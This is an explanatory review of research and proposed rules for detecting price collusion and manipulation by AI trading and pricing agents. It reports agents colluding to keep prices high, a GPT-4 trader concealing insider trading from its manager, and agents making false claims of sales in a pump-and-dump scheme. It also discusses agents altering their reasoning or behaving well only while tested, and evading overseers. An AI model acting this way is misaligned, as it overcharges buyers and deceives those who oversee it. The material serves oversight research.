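Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor could search that text for plans to keep prices high. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined whether agents that reason accurately about their own behaviour also price competitively. Nine models set prices in simulated markets with two sellers, and eight of them also set prices in markets with three. All the sellers in a market ran on the same model. In each of 300 rounds, the sellers saw one another's previous prices, reasoned step by step and chose a new price. The product cost 1 to make, and with two sellers the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

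Lee and Park used a collusion index like Dou and colleagues', where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. They then compared the agents' writing with their actions in two ways.

- Causes: another language model listed the claims of cause and effect in the reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects my sales". The researchers checked these against links they found in the actual prices, sales and profits. A score of 1 means a perfect match.
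- Stance: the researchers used the wording to class each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classed each price the same way, according to whether it was below, above or close to the rival's last price. A gap of 0 means that the words and the prices had the same mix of stances.

The table shows six of the nine models in the two-seller market.

| Model | Collusion index | Accuracy about causes | Gap in stance |
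|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Accuracy about causes had no clear relationship to collusion across the nine models. GPT-5 was the most accurate and still captured more than half of the extra profit available from collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and was among the least accurate. Llama-3.1 8B was about as inaccurate, but it cut prices so far that it earned much less than a competitive seller would. Adding a third seller reduced collusion by GPT-5 and the two Claude models, but their average profits stayed above the competitive level.

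An agent can report its reasoning honestly and still set uncompetitive prices. For example, it might truthfully write that it watches its rival's price, and then match every increase, so that its customers pay more.

Lee and Park claim in their subtitle that monitoring a model's reasoning "cannot detect collusion", which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They did not test whether a monitor could pick out the colluders by reading the reasoning. The Claude models' stated stance closely matched their pricing, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination from the text. Their measure of stance is also crude, since two sellers that both hold the monopoly price would count as neutral. But the results are good evidence that a monitor should not clear an agent just because its reasoning is accurate.

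Reading the reasoning can also cause false alarms, because models write about plans they never carry out. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) found that some pricing agents wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. When trading agents had a chat channel, one model proposed acting together in about 80% of cases, yet its agents did nothing when a partner departed from the plan.

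Agents may hide their reasons too. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader, learned inside information. It usually traded on it and then generally hid this from its manager. A deployer that profits from high prices could also tell its agent to keep plans to collude out of the log.

### Screening prices

A monitor can run a price screen without access to the agents. The monitor chooses a pattern that competition rarely produces, estimates how often it appears in markets thought to be competitive, and flags any market where it is much more common. The missing odd eighths on Nasdaq were one such pattern, and New York stocks were the comparison.

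Suppose sellers of computing time normally cut their prices by about 80 cents for every dollar their costs fall. In a market with two agents, costs drop by $2, but both agents cut their prices by only 10 cents instead of the normal $1.60. A screen would flag them, and the monitor would then have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a surge in demand that week.

Such explanations are common enough that courts are reluctant to rely on prices alone. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) gives the example of petrol stations that repeatedly raise their prices together. They may be colluding, or the wholesale price may have risen for all of them. Economists can try to allow for changes in cost and demand, but Harrington thinks too much doubt will usually remain for a conviction.

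Convicting firms on price patterns would also change how honest firms behave. If the law treated simultaneous price changes as proof of collusion, a competitive seller might delay a price cut to avoid making it at the same time as a rival. Convicting on this basis would also deter colluders less. In the extreme case, if courts convicted at random, a firm would face the same risk whether or not it colluded, so it might as well collude.

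A venue is in a good position to run a screen because it has every seller's prices, although it may know little about their costs. Outsiders can run one on a public ledger, but they can't tell whether ten addresses belong to ten sellers or one. When agents bargain over private channels, perhaps no one has enough prices to compare. Lee and Park add that a screen can detect a problem in a market without showing which agent caused it.

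### Inspecting the pricing program

Harrington's solution is to examine how an agent chooses its prices. Suppose two sellers each earn $3 a day when both charge a high price and $2 when both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts alone earns $4. If its rival responds by charging the low price for the next two days, the undercutter earns $4 + $2 + $2 = $8 over the three days, instead of the $9 it could have earned by keeping its price high. Harrington defines collusion by this scheme of reward and punishment, not by the high price that results.

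When people set prices, a collusive scheme exists only in managers' heads, so courts look for evidence that they communicated. Because an investigator can examine a pricing program's strategy directly, Harrington proposes banning programs with certain properties, whether or not the firms had any contact. One candidate is a program that sets its price by copying a rival's. Two firms could still charge the same price if neither used such a program.

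An investigator could look for a banned property by reading the program. This is feasible for a simple Q-learning program, because its table shows which price it would set in each situation. Harrington accepts that reading the code won't work for deep neural networks, whose decisions are too complex to trace that way. Language models fall into this group.

The alternative is to feed the program test data. An investigator could keep costs and demand the same, lower only the rival's last price from $10 to $9, and record the price the program sets in response. A program that cut its own price from $10 to $7 would merit closer study.

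Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that such tests can cover enough situations. A pricing program may use dozens of changing inputs, and an investigator can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations. A firm could also design a program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars' emissions controls. Harrington acknowledges that a program that keeps learning may no longer use the strategy that produced last year's suspicious prices.

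Harrington proposed finding out which properties to ban by running learning programs in simulated markets, identifying the properties that appear only when prices are high, and repeating the simulations with those properties forbidden. His approach could be useful for agents whose deployers must submit them for testing, but it depends on finding properties that colluding programs have and efficient ones do not.

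### Could the seller have earned more?

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit based on the prices a seller charged. The audit measures regret, the extra profit the seller could have earned by replacing some of its prices with others while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

regret = highest average profit from replacing prices − actual average profit

Suppose an agent sells phone cases that cost it $4 each, and it can charge $8, $9 or $10. Half its days are quiet and half are busy, and the agent can tell which is which. The table shows how many cases it would sell and how much profit it would make at each price, given its rival's prices.

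| | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 10 sales, $40 | 3 sales, $15 | 1 sale, $6 |
| Busy day | 29 sales, $116 | 28 sales, $140 | 20 sales, $120 |

The agent charges $8 on quiet days and $10 on busy ones, so it earns an average of $80 a day. If it had charged $9 whenever it charged $10, it would have averaged $90. Its regret is therefore $10 a day.

A competitive seller would normally find those profits and take them. A seller might pass them up for fear that its rival will retaliate, but the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed and so leaves out that threat. A seller that holds back to preserve a cartel will therefore have regret. The audit should also catch the biased learners in Dou and colleagues' trading market, which passed up profits without any threat of punishment.

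The audit has to consider each price separately. In the example, charging the best single price, $8, every day would have earned $78 on average, less than the agent's $80. An auditor who compared the agent only with sellers that never change their price would therefore find no regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that this weaker test can fail even when sellers have no special knowledge of demand. One seller can lead a learning rival into high prices that benefit both, and both will pass the test.

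The auditor has to estimate how many cases the agent would have sold at $9 on the busy days when it charged $10. Hartline and colleagues' original method requires the seller's program to try every price occasionally. For each round, the program records the price, the sales and the probability of choosing each price. If it charges $9 on 5% of busy days, the auditor gives each of those days 20 times its normal weight to estimate what $9 would have earned on all busy days.

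Sellers may have good reasons to avoid some prices, so the 2025 version lets them. For a price the seller never tries, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. The seller passes only if its regret would be low even under that assumption.

Unlike a screen, this audit needs only one seller's records, and a failure points to that seller. It is also less drastic than San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting, which Hartline and colleagues criticise for excluding programs that would make the market more competitive.

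But a seller can pass by appearing to have higher costs. If the phone cases cost $6.50 each, the agent would earn $70 on a busy day at either $9 or $10, and its regret would disappear. The auditor may not know the true cost, so the method uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the lowest regret. In 2025 simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers with high prices had high regret when the auditor used a narrow range of costs, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. A regulator would therefore have to investigate the product's true cost, as the monitor of PJM's electricity market does for power plants.

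A poorly designed program may also fail without colluding. Hartline and colleagues argue that regulators could still require every seller to pass, because programs that pass are available and firms can adapt others at little cost. That would be a major legal change, since a firm could break the rule without agreeing to anything or even knowing that its prices were too high.

The deployer holds most of the data and would need a legal duty to keep it. A venue could confirm the prices and sales, which would make them harder to falsify, but it could not confirm the probabilities behind them. The method is also unsuitable for one-off goods, because an agent that sells a single folding bike leaves no record from which to estimate what other prices would have earned.

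### Forcing a price cut

If two agents charge high prices, an investigator can make one undercut the other and see how the rival responds. Tran and Yu did this in simulated markets. They copied a running market with its agents' histories and notes, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. Both markets used the same random settings, so that any difference would come from the cut.

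For example, suppose two sellers both charge 1.81, and in the copy one cuts its price to 1.63. If the other charges 1.81 in the original market and 1.63 in the copy, it has matched the cut in full. A seller interested only in its current profit would also lower its price, by about 29% to 44% of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore looked for a larger response, and for evidence that undercutting was unprofitable.

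The researchers first checked the test on Q-learning sellers, which they expected to punish undercutting. The sellers answered a price cut with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the undercutter lost money. The researchers then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning against different kinds of rival, and tested each trained agent against a copy of itself.

| Training rival | Price when paired with a copy | Response to a 10% cut |
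|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | Near the competitive price | None |
| A seller that copied the agent's last price | About twice the cost | None |
| A seller that often undercut the agent | About twice the cost | Matched in full |

A price screen could not distinguish the last two agents, because both charged slightly more than the monopoly price and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. But the agent that trained against a copying rival had only learned not to cut prices. If its partner cut prices, the partner gained and the agent did not retaliate. The agent that trained against an undercutting rival had learned to match cuts, so two copies of it could hold each other to the high price.

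This enforcement was fragile. Undercutting by 10% lost money in only four of nine training runs. In the run the researchers examined most closely, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed. No agent learned by itself to start the costly price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival during training.

Among nine pricing agents without this training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It did so by matching them in full, but reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several others charged high prices because they followed rules that had little to do with the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should have left the relative price unchanged, six of seven price measurements changed.

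Trading agents showed even less sign of enforcing collusion. No language model punished a partner for trading more aggressively unless the researchers had told it to. Q-learning traders made extra profits without punishing their partners, as Dou and colleagues had found in noisy markets. When there was little noise, these traders did respond to aggressive trading, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

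The right remedy depends on whether the sellers punish price cuts. A high price without enforcement may disappear once one seller tries a lower one, while two sellers that match each other's cuts may also respond to a newcomer. Buyers pay too much in both cases, so a high price still matters even if tests find no punishment.

These tests covered small trained models and short price cuts. An agent that punishes only large or repeated cuts could pass. Lee and Park also warn that agents may change their reasoning when they detect a probe.

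Getting a usable copy is harder outside a laboratory, because an investigator would need the agent's model, instructions and memory, as well as a realistic copy of its market. Hosted models also add noise, because they may answer the same question differently each time. When Tran and Yu made two identical copies of a market, models they ran on their own servers gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of calls, but models they reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23% to 45%. An investigator can compensate by running more tests.

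A venue could try a live probe by having someone make a real offer at a low price. But it couldn't observe the same market without the offer, so it couldn't be sure that a rival's next price was a response to it.

### Manipulation in several steps

Collusion happens between agents, and some manipulation also becomes visible only when a monitor connects what several agents did. Li and colleagues studied this in the simulated market they used to test wallet checks. The market had ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and each run lasted 72 rounds. The wallet's software checked each trading request, then allowed it, flagged it but let it through, or blocked it.

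In one run, an agent called GoldenWhale created a token named MOON and kept about 35 million units.

1. GoldenWhale privately asked another agent, CryptoGuru, to promote MOON.
2. CryptoGuru bought some and publicly predicted that the price would rise three to five times. In private, it planned when to sell.
3. A third agent, HappyTrader, cited this prediction and bought about $4,000 worth.
4. The wallet blocked early attempts by GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru to sell, but both announced that they had sold.
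5. Much later, the wallet blocked four more of GoldenWhale's requests in a row. In the next round, it flagged another request without blocking it, and GoldenWhale's entire holding disappeared from its account.

Creating a token, recommending it and selling it can each be legitimate. A monitor can recognize the scheme only if it knows that the people promoting MOON were planning to sell it. The wallet's software could access some earlier messages from the same agent, but not both sides of the conversation.

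Across four runs with the checks turned on, the software classed 2,878 requests as possible abuse and blocked 503 of them (17.5%). It blocked nearly half of the requests it labelled as pump-and-dump, where promoters drive up a price before selling, but only 11% of those labelled as coordinated manipulation.

These figures do not measure the software's accuracy, because the software both labelled the requests and decided what to do with them. Some blocked requests may have been harmless. The researchers had told the agents to launch a token, promote it and sell, so the agents did not invent the scheme. Li and colleagues also did not establish that HappyTrader lost money. The example is useful mainly because it shows that a monitor has to combine private messages, public claims, trading requests and account balances.

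A venue that hosts the chat and holds the accounts could combine the records. On a blockchain, anyone could trace the tokens, but the messages might be in two deployers' logs and the blocked requests in a wallet provider's logs. Reviewing the records also takes time. In this small experiment, two researchers separately screened 576 rounds of activity, and a third decided the 13 cases where they disagreed.

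### Why most alarms can be false

A test can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if few agents collude. Suppose a monitor tests 10,000 pairs of agents, of which 1% collude. The test catches 90% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

| | Pairs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

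Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. That is much better than the 1% expected from guessing, but a monitor that fined every flagged pair would punish more than five honest pairs for each colluding one.

Harrington suggests comparing how often a test flags colluders with how often it flags competitors. Here the ratio is 90% to 5%, or 18 to 1. A monitor can raise this ratio by requiring stronger evidence, but will then miss more colluders. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common collusion is, which nobody knows for markets for AI agents. If 10% of the pairs colluded, the same test would give 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so two thirds would be correct.

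A market of 142 agents contains about ten thousand pairs, and a market with ten times as many agents contains about a million. A monitor would have to concentrate on agents that sell similar things to the same customers.

A second test on the flagged pairs would reduce false alarms. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 colluding pairs and wrongly flag about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so about 76% of the remaining alarms would be correct. It would also miss nine colluding pairs that the first test caught. But two price screens would often make the same mistake, since an unnoticed rise in costs could trigger a false alarm in both. A forced price cut is a better second test because it relies on different evidence.

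The order of the tests also affects the cost. Suppose a full investigation costs $10,000 and a forced price cut costs $500.

| | Investigate every alarm | Test the alarms again first |
|---|---|---|
| Second tests | None | 585, for $292,500 |
| Full investigations | 585, for $5.85 million | 106, for $1.06 million |
| Colluding pairs found | 90 | 81 |
| Cost per colluding pair found | $65,000 | About $16,700 |

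The computing may be cheap. Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's models for their whole study, although they also used their own servers. Most of the expense would come from obtaining the agents, rebuilding their markets and paying people to check the innocent explanations.

A venue can reasonably run the first screen, since it already has the prices. It cannot finish the investigation without the deployers' reasoning logs, cost records and copies of their agents. A deployer could test its own agent, but it can't examine its rival's and may profit from collusion. The investigator therefore needs the power to demand records from both firms and a duty to keep each firm's costs and strategy from the other, since sharing them could help the firms collude.

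## Current proposals for markets of AI agents

A competition authority can demand a firm's records once it suspects a cartel. In most markets, though, no one requires the firm to record its agents' reasoning or test the agents before they set prices. Proposals from 2026, very few of which are law, would fill this gap. They differ mainly on who should do this work.

### Deployers and marketplaces

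*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's AI Safety Institute, sorts deployments into three tiers by the weakest set of common rules that binds any two agents dealing with each other.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | Who can act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | An insurer's agents pass claims to one another | That organisation |
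| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a marketplace operator | Rival sellers' pricing agents share a marketplace | Each deployer for its own agent, and the operator for what passes between agents |
| Open environments | Nobody | An agent buys from a stranger's agent on the open internet | Each deployer for its own agent, with anything more left to voluntary cooperation |

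A venue that sets terms for its customers' agents belongs in the middle tier, and a peer-to-peer market belongs in the last. A firm can also change tiers without noticing. For example, if it builds a help-desk agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the firm is now dealing with software it does not control.

Reid and colleagues illustrate collusion with an example in which several large businesses sell the same kinds of goods on an online marketplace. Each business tells its agent to maximise its profit margin, and the marketplace's terms forbid collusion. The agents watch one another's prices and learn that rivals match every price cut and often follow increases. Prices settle well above the competitive level. The sellers have sent each other no messages, so there are no communications to use as evidence of collusion.

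In the scenario with safeguards, each seller monitors its own agent's reasoning. A seller that finds its agent reasoning toward collusion must tell the marketplace and withdraw the agent. If the sellers miss it, the marketplace detects the matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents involved. Because collusion is profitable, Reid and colleagues want the marketplace's terms to require every seller to monitor its agent and share what it finds. They also suggest testing whether an agent behaves differently when told in its instructions that nobody is watching.

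This is a sensible division of labour, but the outcome described is too optimistic. Agents can reach high prices without writing anything suspicious, as the pricing experiments showed. Reid and colleagues themselves warn that training an agent to avoid suspicious messages may teach it to collude in less visible ways. Automatic suspension is also risky, because a rise in wholesale costs could get every honest seller suspended on the same day.

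The marketplace's own incentives are a bigger problem. Suppose it takes a 10% commission and sellers would sell 1,000 pairs of headphones at a competitive price of $20, earning the marketplace $2,000. If collusion raised the price to $24 and cut sales to 900, the marketplace would earn $2,160. It might eventually lose shoppers to a rival, but in the short term it has no financial reason to look hard for collusion.

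The report leaves out most of this difficulty because it does not cover market failures of the platform itself or cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. Probably the most important such case is a seller that finds its agent colluding and says nothing.

### What nobody can do in open environments

Without a marketplace operator, a deployer can still protect itself by treating every other agent as untrustworthy, limiting what its own agent may spend, and refusing to deal outside systems it trusts. A spending limit of $500 a day caps how much a cartel can overcharge one buyer, but it does not help reveal the cartel.

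Reid and colleagues identify several tasks that no existing organisation can perform across an open market.

- Issue and cancel identities. Technical standards for digital credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began to give out free security certificates automatically. Cancelling a credential is also hard when its issuer has no contact with everyone who might check it.
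- Keep reliable reputations. One trader can create many agents that praise each other. Systems that use language models to summarise reputations also tend to give praise too much weight.
- Watch the whole population. A marketplace operator sits between the traders and can compare them, but an open market has nobody in that position.
- Stop a failure that is spreading across platforms. No operator can halt the others, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

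The identity problem is already visible on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner. If those agents were traders, one person might be behind a price that 88 sellers seemed to have set independently.

Outside researchers found wash trades on public crypto ledgers, so it is slightly too strong to say that nobody monitors, though the researchers had no power to act on what they found.

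Reid and colleagues identify the gaps but do not recommend policies, leaving governments to decide whether to fill them. They defer trades between two consumers' personal agents, with no organisation on either side, to future work. The sale of the folding bike would be one of these trades if it happened on the open internet.

### Certifying a model before it sets prices

Another approach is to test agents before they enter a market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls for a behavioural certificate for any agent that reasons in text and makes market decisions. Under the proposal, the law would presume that such agents collude, and firms that use them would have to show otherwise. In practice, much of that work would fall to the developers who train the models.

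Their evidence comes from a simulated market with two sellers, both running on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The product cost $1 to make. The sellers started within five cents of the competitive price and then set prices for 300 rounds. The table shows averages over 20 runs, and the collusion index is again based on profits.

| Treatment | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 0 |
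| Monopoly benchmark | $1.92 | 1 |
| Told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Also told that someone will monitor its behaviour | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Also given a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |
| Fined by another copy of the model | $1.64 | 0.39 |
| Steered internally towards competition | $1.49 | 0.01 |

Under the ban on collusion, customers still paid 29% more than under competition. The ban seems to work on the index alone because the sellers set prices so badly that they lost sales and most of the extra profit. With the definition of a cartel, profits were almost exactly competitive, but prices were 40% too high. Those agents would have passed a certification based on profits alone, so the researchers would also require prices close to the competitive level.

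The last row shows the results of a different technique. The researchers replayed earlier runs to find the moments that most raised or lowered later profits. From the model's reasoning at those moments, they calculated a pattern of internal activity associated with collusion, which they could then add or subtract while the model was writing. Subtracting it brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding it raised the index to 0.78.

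The reasoning barely reflected the change. When another language model read it and estimated the probability of collusion, its average answer stayed between 32% and 34%. A panel of seven models did no better at telling the collusive sellers from the competitive ones. These results support the case for testing what agents do, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because tampering with a model's internals may break a link between its reasoning and actions that would otherwise hold.

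#### What the certificate would cover

The researchers have not designed a full test, but they set out some conditions for one.

1. The test markets must stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass.
2. Examiners must judge prices and profits, not the agent's stated reasons.
3. The agent must face a range of rivals, including copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
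4. The certificate applies only to a fixed template of instructions. Adding instructions, training the model further or altering its internal activity makes it void.

The last condition is necessary because a one-sentence instruction can change how an agent sets prices, but it also makes the scheme awkward to use. A shop that told its agent to clear the winter coats by Friday might lose its certificate. A narrow certificate could cover one product category in one country, but a retailer with 200 categories in ten countries might then need 2,000 of them. A broad certificate for a whole model would be cheaper but would provide much less information about any particular market.

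An agent may also recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. The researchers suggest examining the model's internals for signs that it has detected a test. A regulator would have to get access to those internals from the developer.

#### Is the presumption fair?

Critics can object that a simulation with two sellers proves little about real markets. The researchers reply that real markets have features that make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. Some do, but many also have more sellers and new entrants. A study of German petrol stations, cited by Reid and colleagues, provides better support. It found that margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three stations after those stations adopted pricing software. That software did not use language models and had no communication channel.

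A rule for agents that reason in text would miss pricing software like the petrol stations', as well as the Q-learning traders that learned to collude in simulations. It would also put models that behave well under unwarranted suspicion. When the researchers gave similar instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the ban on collusion worked better. A better rule would cover every kind of automated pricing but let firms rely on evidence about their particular agent.

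Another objection is that restricting agents creates a double standard, because people may lawfully watch a rival's price and follow it. The researchers answer that the law tolerates this only because people find tacit collusion hard to sustain, and agents remove that difficulty. They leave out another reason, which is that courts have no workable order to give. With certification, a court could order a firm to use a certified agent.

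### One supplier for all the sellers

Certification treats each seller separately, but rivals may buy their agents from the same company. Reid and colleagues note that major retailers already use automatic pricing from vendors such as Revionics. The best-known dispute over a shared supplier concerns RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords.

In August 2024 the Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage. They alleged that competing landlords gave it private data on their rents and leases, and that its software used the data to recommend what each should charge. Suppose a landlord is deciding whether to cut the rent on an empty flat from $2,000 to $1,900. Without inside information, the landlord might make the cut for fear of losing tenants to the building next door. Software with data on what the neighbours' new tenants agreed to pay can recommend holding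 out for $2,000, without the landlords ever speaking to each other.

In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents. Any private data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would also remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor would check that it complied. Because the settlement covered a single supplier, the Department did not have to divide the monitor's cost among several firms, a problem that had discouraged it from appointing a monitor for the Nasdaq dealers.

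These terms deal with shared data, but a shared language model can align prices even when no data is shared. If 50 people ask the same model what to charge for a used folding bike, many may be told $65. Deleting everyone's private data would not prevent this. A regulator could ask the developer to test how copies of its model price against each other, which is one of the conditions for certification.

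The developer might also look for collusion by comparing its customers' agents. But it would then be gathering rivals' prices and plans in one place, a practice that led to antitrust lawsuits against RealPage. If a developer takes on this task, the staff who monitor customers must not share what they learn with those who build or sell pricing tools.

California has a broader law, which since January 2026 has prohibited using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also lets people bring a case without direct evidence of a conspiracy, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out. That helps with software like RealPage's, but it is less clear that the law would reach sellers who happened to choose the same model without agreeing to anything.

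### Overseers, confessions and audits

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the methods that enforcers have long used against human cartels and proposes a version of each for AI agents.

| Method | Use against human cartels | Version for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Reduce the agent's reward, remove its tools or suspend it | The deployer can replace it with a slightly different agent |
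| Leniency | The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by confessing first | Spare the first agent that reports the others | The agent may not know that it is colluding |
| Monitoring and audits | Authorities screen bids for public contracts | Overseer agents watch trades and messages, with some audits at random | Agents with the same training may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed bids hide rivals' offers | Delay or combine the price data that agents see | Honest cooperation suffers too |
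| Governance | Agencies rotate staff so that they don't get too close to an industry | Separate overseers from operators and rotate the overseers | People cannot review millions of interactions a day |

Fining the firm that deployed the agent largely solves the difficulty with sanctions, because the firm still owes the fine however many new agents it deploys. This works only where someone can identify the firm, so it is of little use in an anonymous market.

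#### Paying a seller to break ranks

Leniency is the most original of these proposals and the hardest to transfer to markets of AI agents. Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) for pricing software. Suppose two sellers each sell 50 phone cases a week at $10, earning $500. If one cuts its price to $9, it sells 80 cases and earns $720. Its rival then retaliates by charging $7, and the first seller's revenue falls to $270. Both sellers keep their prices at $10 because they fear that loss.

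Under Banerjee's scheme, a regulator promises to make up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if others retaliate. With a guarantee of $720, the regulator would owe that seller $450 a week if they did. Retaliation no longer hurts the first seller to cut, so each seller wants to be first. In theory, prices fall immediately and the regulator never pays anything.

In a real market, the rival might charge $7 because it has found a cheaper factory. The regulator would then pay a seller for losing to a better competitor. Two firms could also stage a price war and share the proceeds. Idowu and colleagues recognise that agents might take turns to collude and report each other for the reward.

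The more familiar kind of leniency, immunity for whoever confesses, also has a legal problem. Immunity let MAN avoid an enormous fine, but a firm whose agent has learned tacit collusion by itself has probably broken no law, so it gains nothing from immunity. A marketplace could create a threat of punishment by banning high prices in its terms, but it would need to define "high" and be willing to expel paying customers.

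#### Who controls the overseer

Idowu and colleagues propose a separate overseer agent with no stake in the trades. To keep oversight independent, they also argue that the team that tunes agents for profit should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that outsiders should review the system periodically. They would let human operators suspend agents or freeze the market when an alarm is serious enough. The NASD's history is a good argument for these measures.

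Outside an experiment, even a separate overseer needs funding and data from the firms it watches. An overseer built on the same model as the traders may also share their blind spots. If traders can learn which patterns lead to penalties, they may avoid those patterns and still keep prices high. Random audits and changes of overseer make this harder, but they also make oversight more expensive.

#### Hiding prices from rivals

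Market design avoids some of these problems because it does not require anyone to prove collusion. In 2016 the European Commission got container shipping lines to stop announcing price increases they had not committed to, because rivals could use the announcements as signals. A marketplace for agents might publish only last week's average price, so that no agent could spot and punish a discount within minutes. New competitors can also help. According to Idowu and colleagues, three French mobile operators had avoided launching cheap brands until a fourth operator entered in 2012.

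But information that helps a cartel also helps customers to shop around and outsiders to investigate. Christie and Schultz could not have found the missing odd eighths without detailed quotes. One compromise would give the monitor the full record immediately and the traders a delayed summary. Buyers would still need current offers, and a seller's agent can pretend to be a buyer, so the delay would work better for completed sales than for asking prices.

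### Rules in force and rules under discussion

Regulators can already apply several rules to firms that trade through AI agents, although lawmakers wrote those rules with other technology in mind.

| Subject | In force | Under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Rivals may not agree on prices, whether or not they use software to do it | A certificate before an agent may set prices |
| Surveillance | US exchanges must police their traders, and MiCA gives crypto firms in the EU a similar duty | Compulsory sharing of agents' reasoning logs with a marketplace |
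| Identity | Brokers must identify their customers | Know-your-agent checks in every trade |
| Emergency stops | EU firms that use trading algorithms must be able to cancel all their orders at once, and exchanges must be able to halt trading | A halt that works across many platforms |

The CFTC has begun to consider what should change, though the topics it has announced for discussion are not draft rules. In September 2026 it announced a series of public meetings on financial technology. The first, on 28 October, was to cover AI and "agentic finance", in which agents trade or pay for their principals. *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported before the meeting that one panel would discuss whether and how the agency's rules should apply when agents trade for market participants.

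Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that CFTC Chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach that takes account of the risks, and asked the industry for its views. The industry knows the technology best, but it would also have to pay to comply with any new duty, so its answers need the same scrutiny as the reasons Nasdaq dealers gave for their wide spreads.

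#### Liability, registration and identity

Liability is the easiest of these questions to answer in principle. A firm that chooses an agent, profits from its trades and can switch it off should be responsible for the agent's misconduct, even if nobody ordered it. Liability is harder to establish for offences that depend on intent, such as spoofing. A regulator could instead punish the firm for failing to test or supervise the agent, which is easier to prove but usually carries a smaller penalty.

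Registering companies makes more sense than registering agents, because software cannot pay a fine and its owner can quickly make a thousand copies of it. A company that runs trading agents for the public resembles the brokers and advisers that already register. But like MiCA's surveillance duty, registering only these companies would not cover people who run agents for their own accounts.

A know-your-agent check resembles a bank's check on a new customer.

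1. A trusted issuer verifies the person or firm behind an agent.
2. It gives the agent a digital credential that others cannot forge.
3. The agent shows the credential before it trades.
4. The other side checks that the credential is genuine and that the issuer has not cancelled it.

Early versions of agent credentials exist in payments. Reid and colleagues report that in January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the shop, its bank and the card issuer recognise that an agent made the purchase. A trading venue could use similar credentials to spot a wash trade between two agents with the same owner.

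These checks would do much less about collusion. Ten sellers with valid credentials can still agree to keep their prices high, although the monitor would know who they are. Determined manipulators could also use other people's identities or set up several companies. In an open market, the checks only work if participants refuse to trade with agents that have no credentials, and a buyer's agent may not refuse when an anonymous seller is $10 cheaper.

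#### Human accountability and market-wide stops

The Bank of England has treated AI agents mainly as a threat to financial stability. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK's financial system as a whole, warned that AI trading models could collude or manipulate markets without their human managers intending or knowing it. It added that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make it more likely. A year earlier Hall, then a member of the committee, had proposed that firms test trading agents alongside other agents before using them, set tight limits on their losses and train them to follow regulators' rulebooks.

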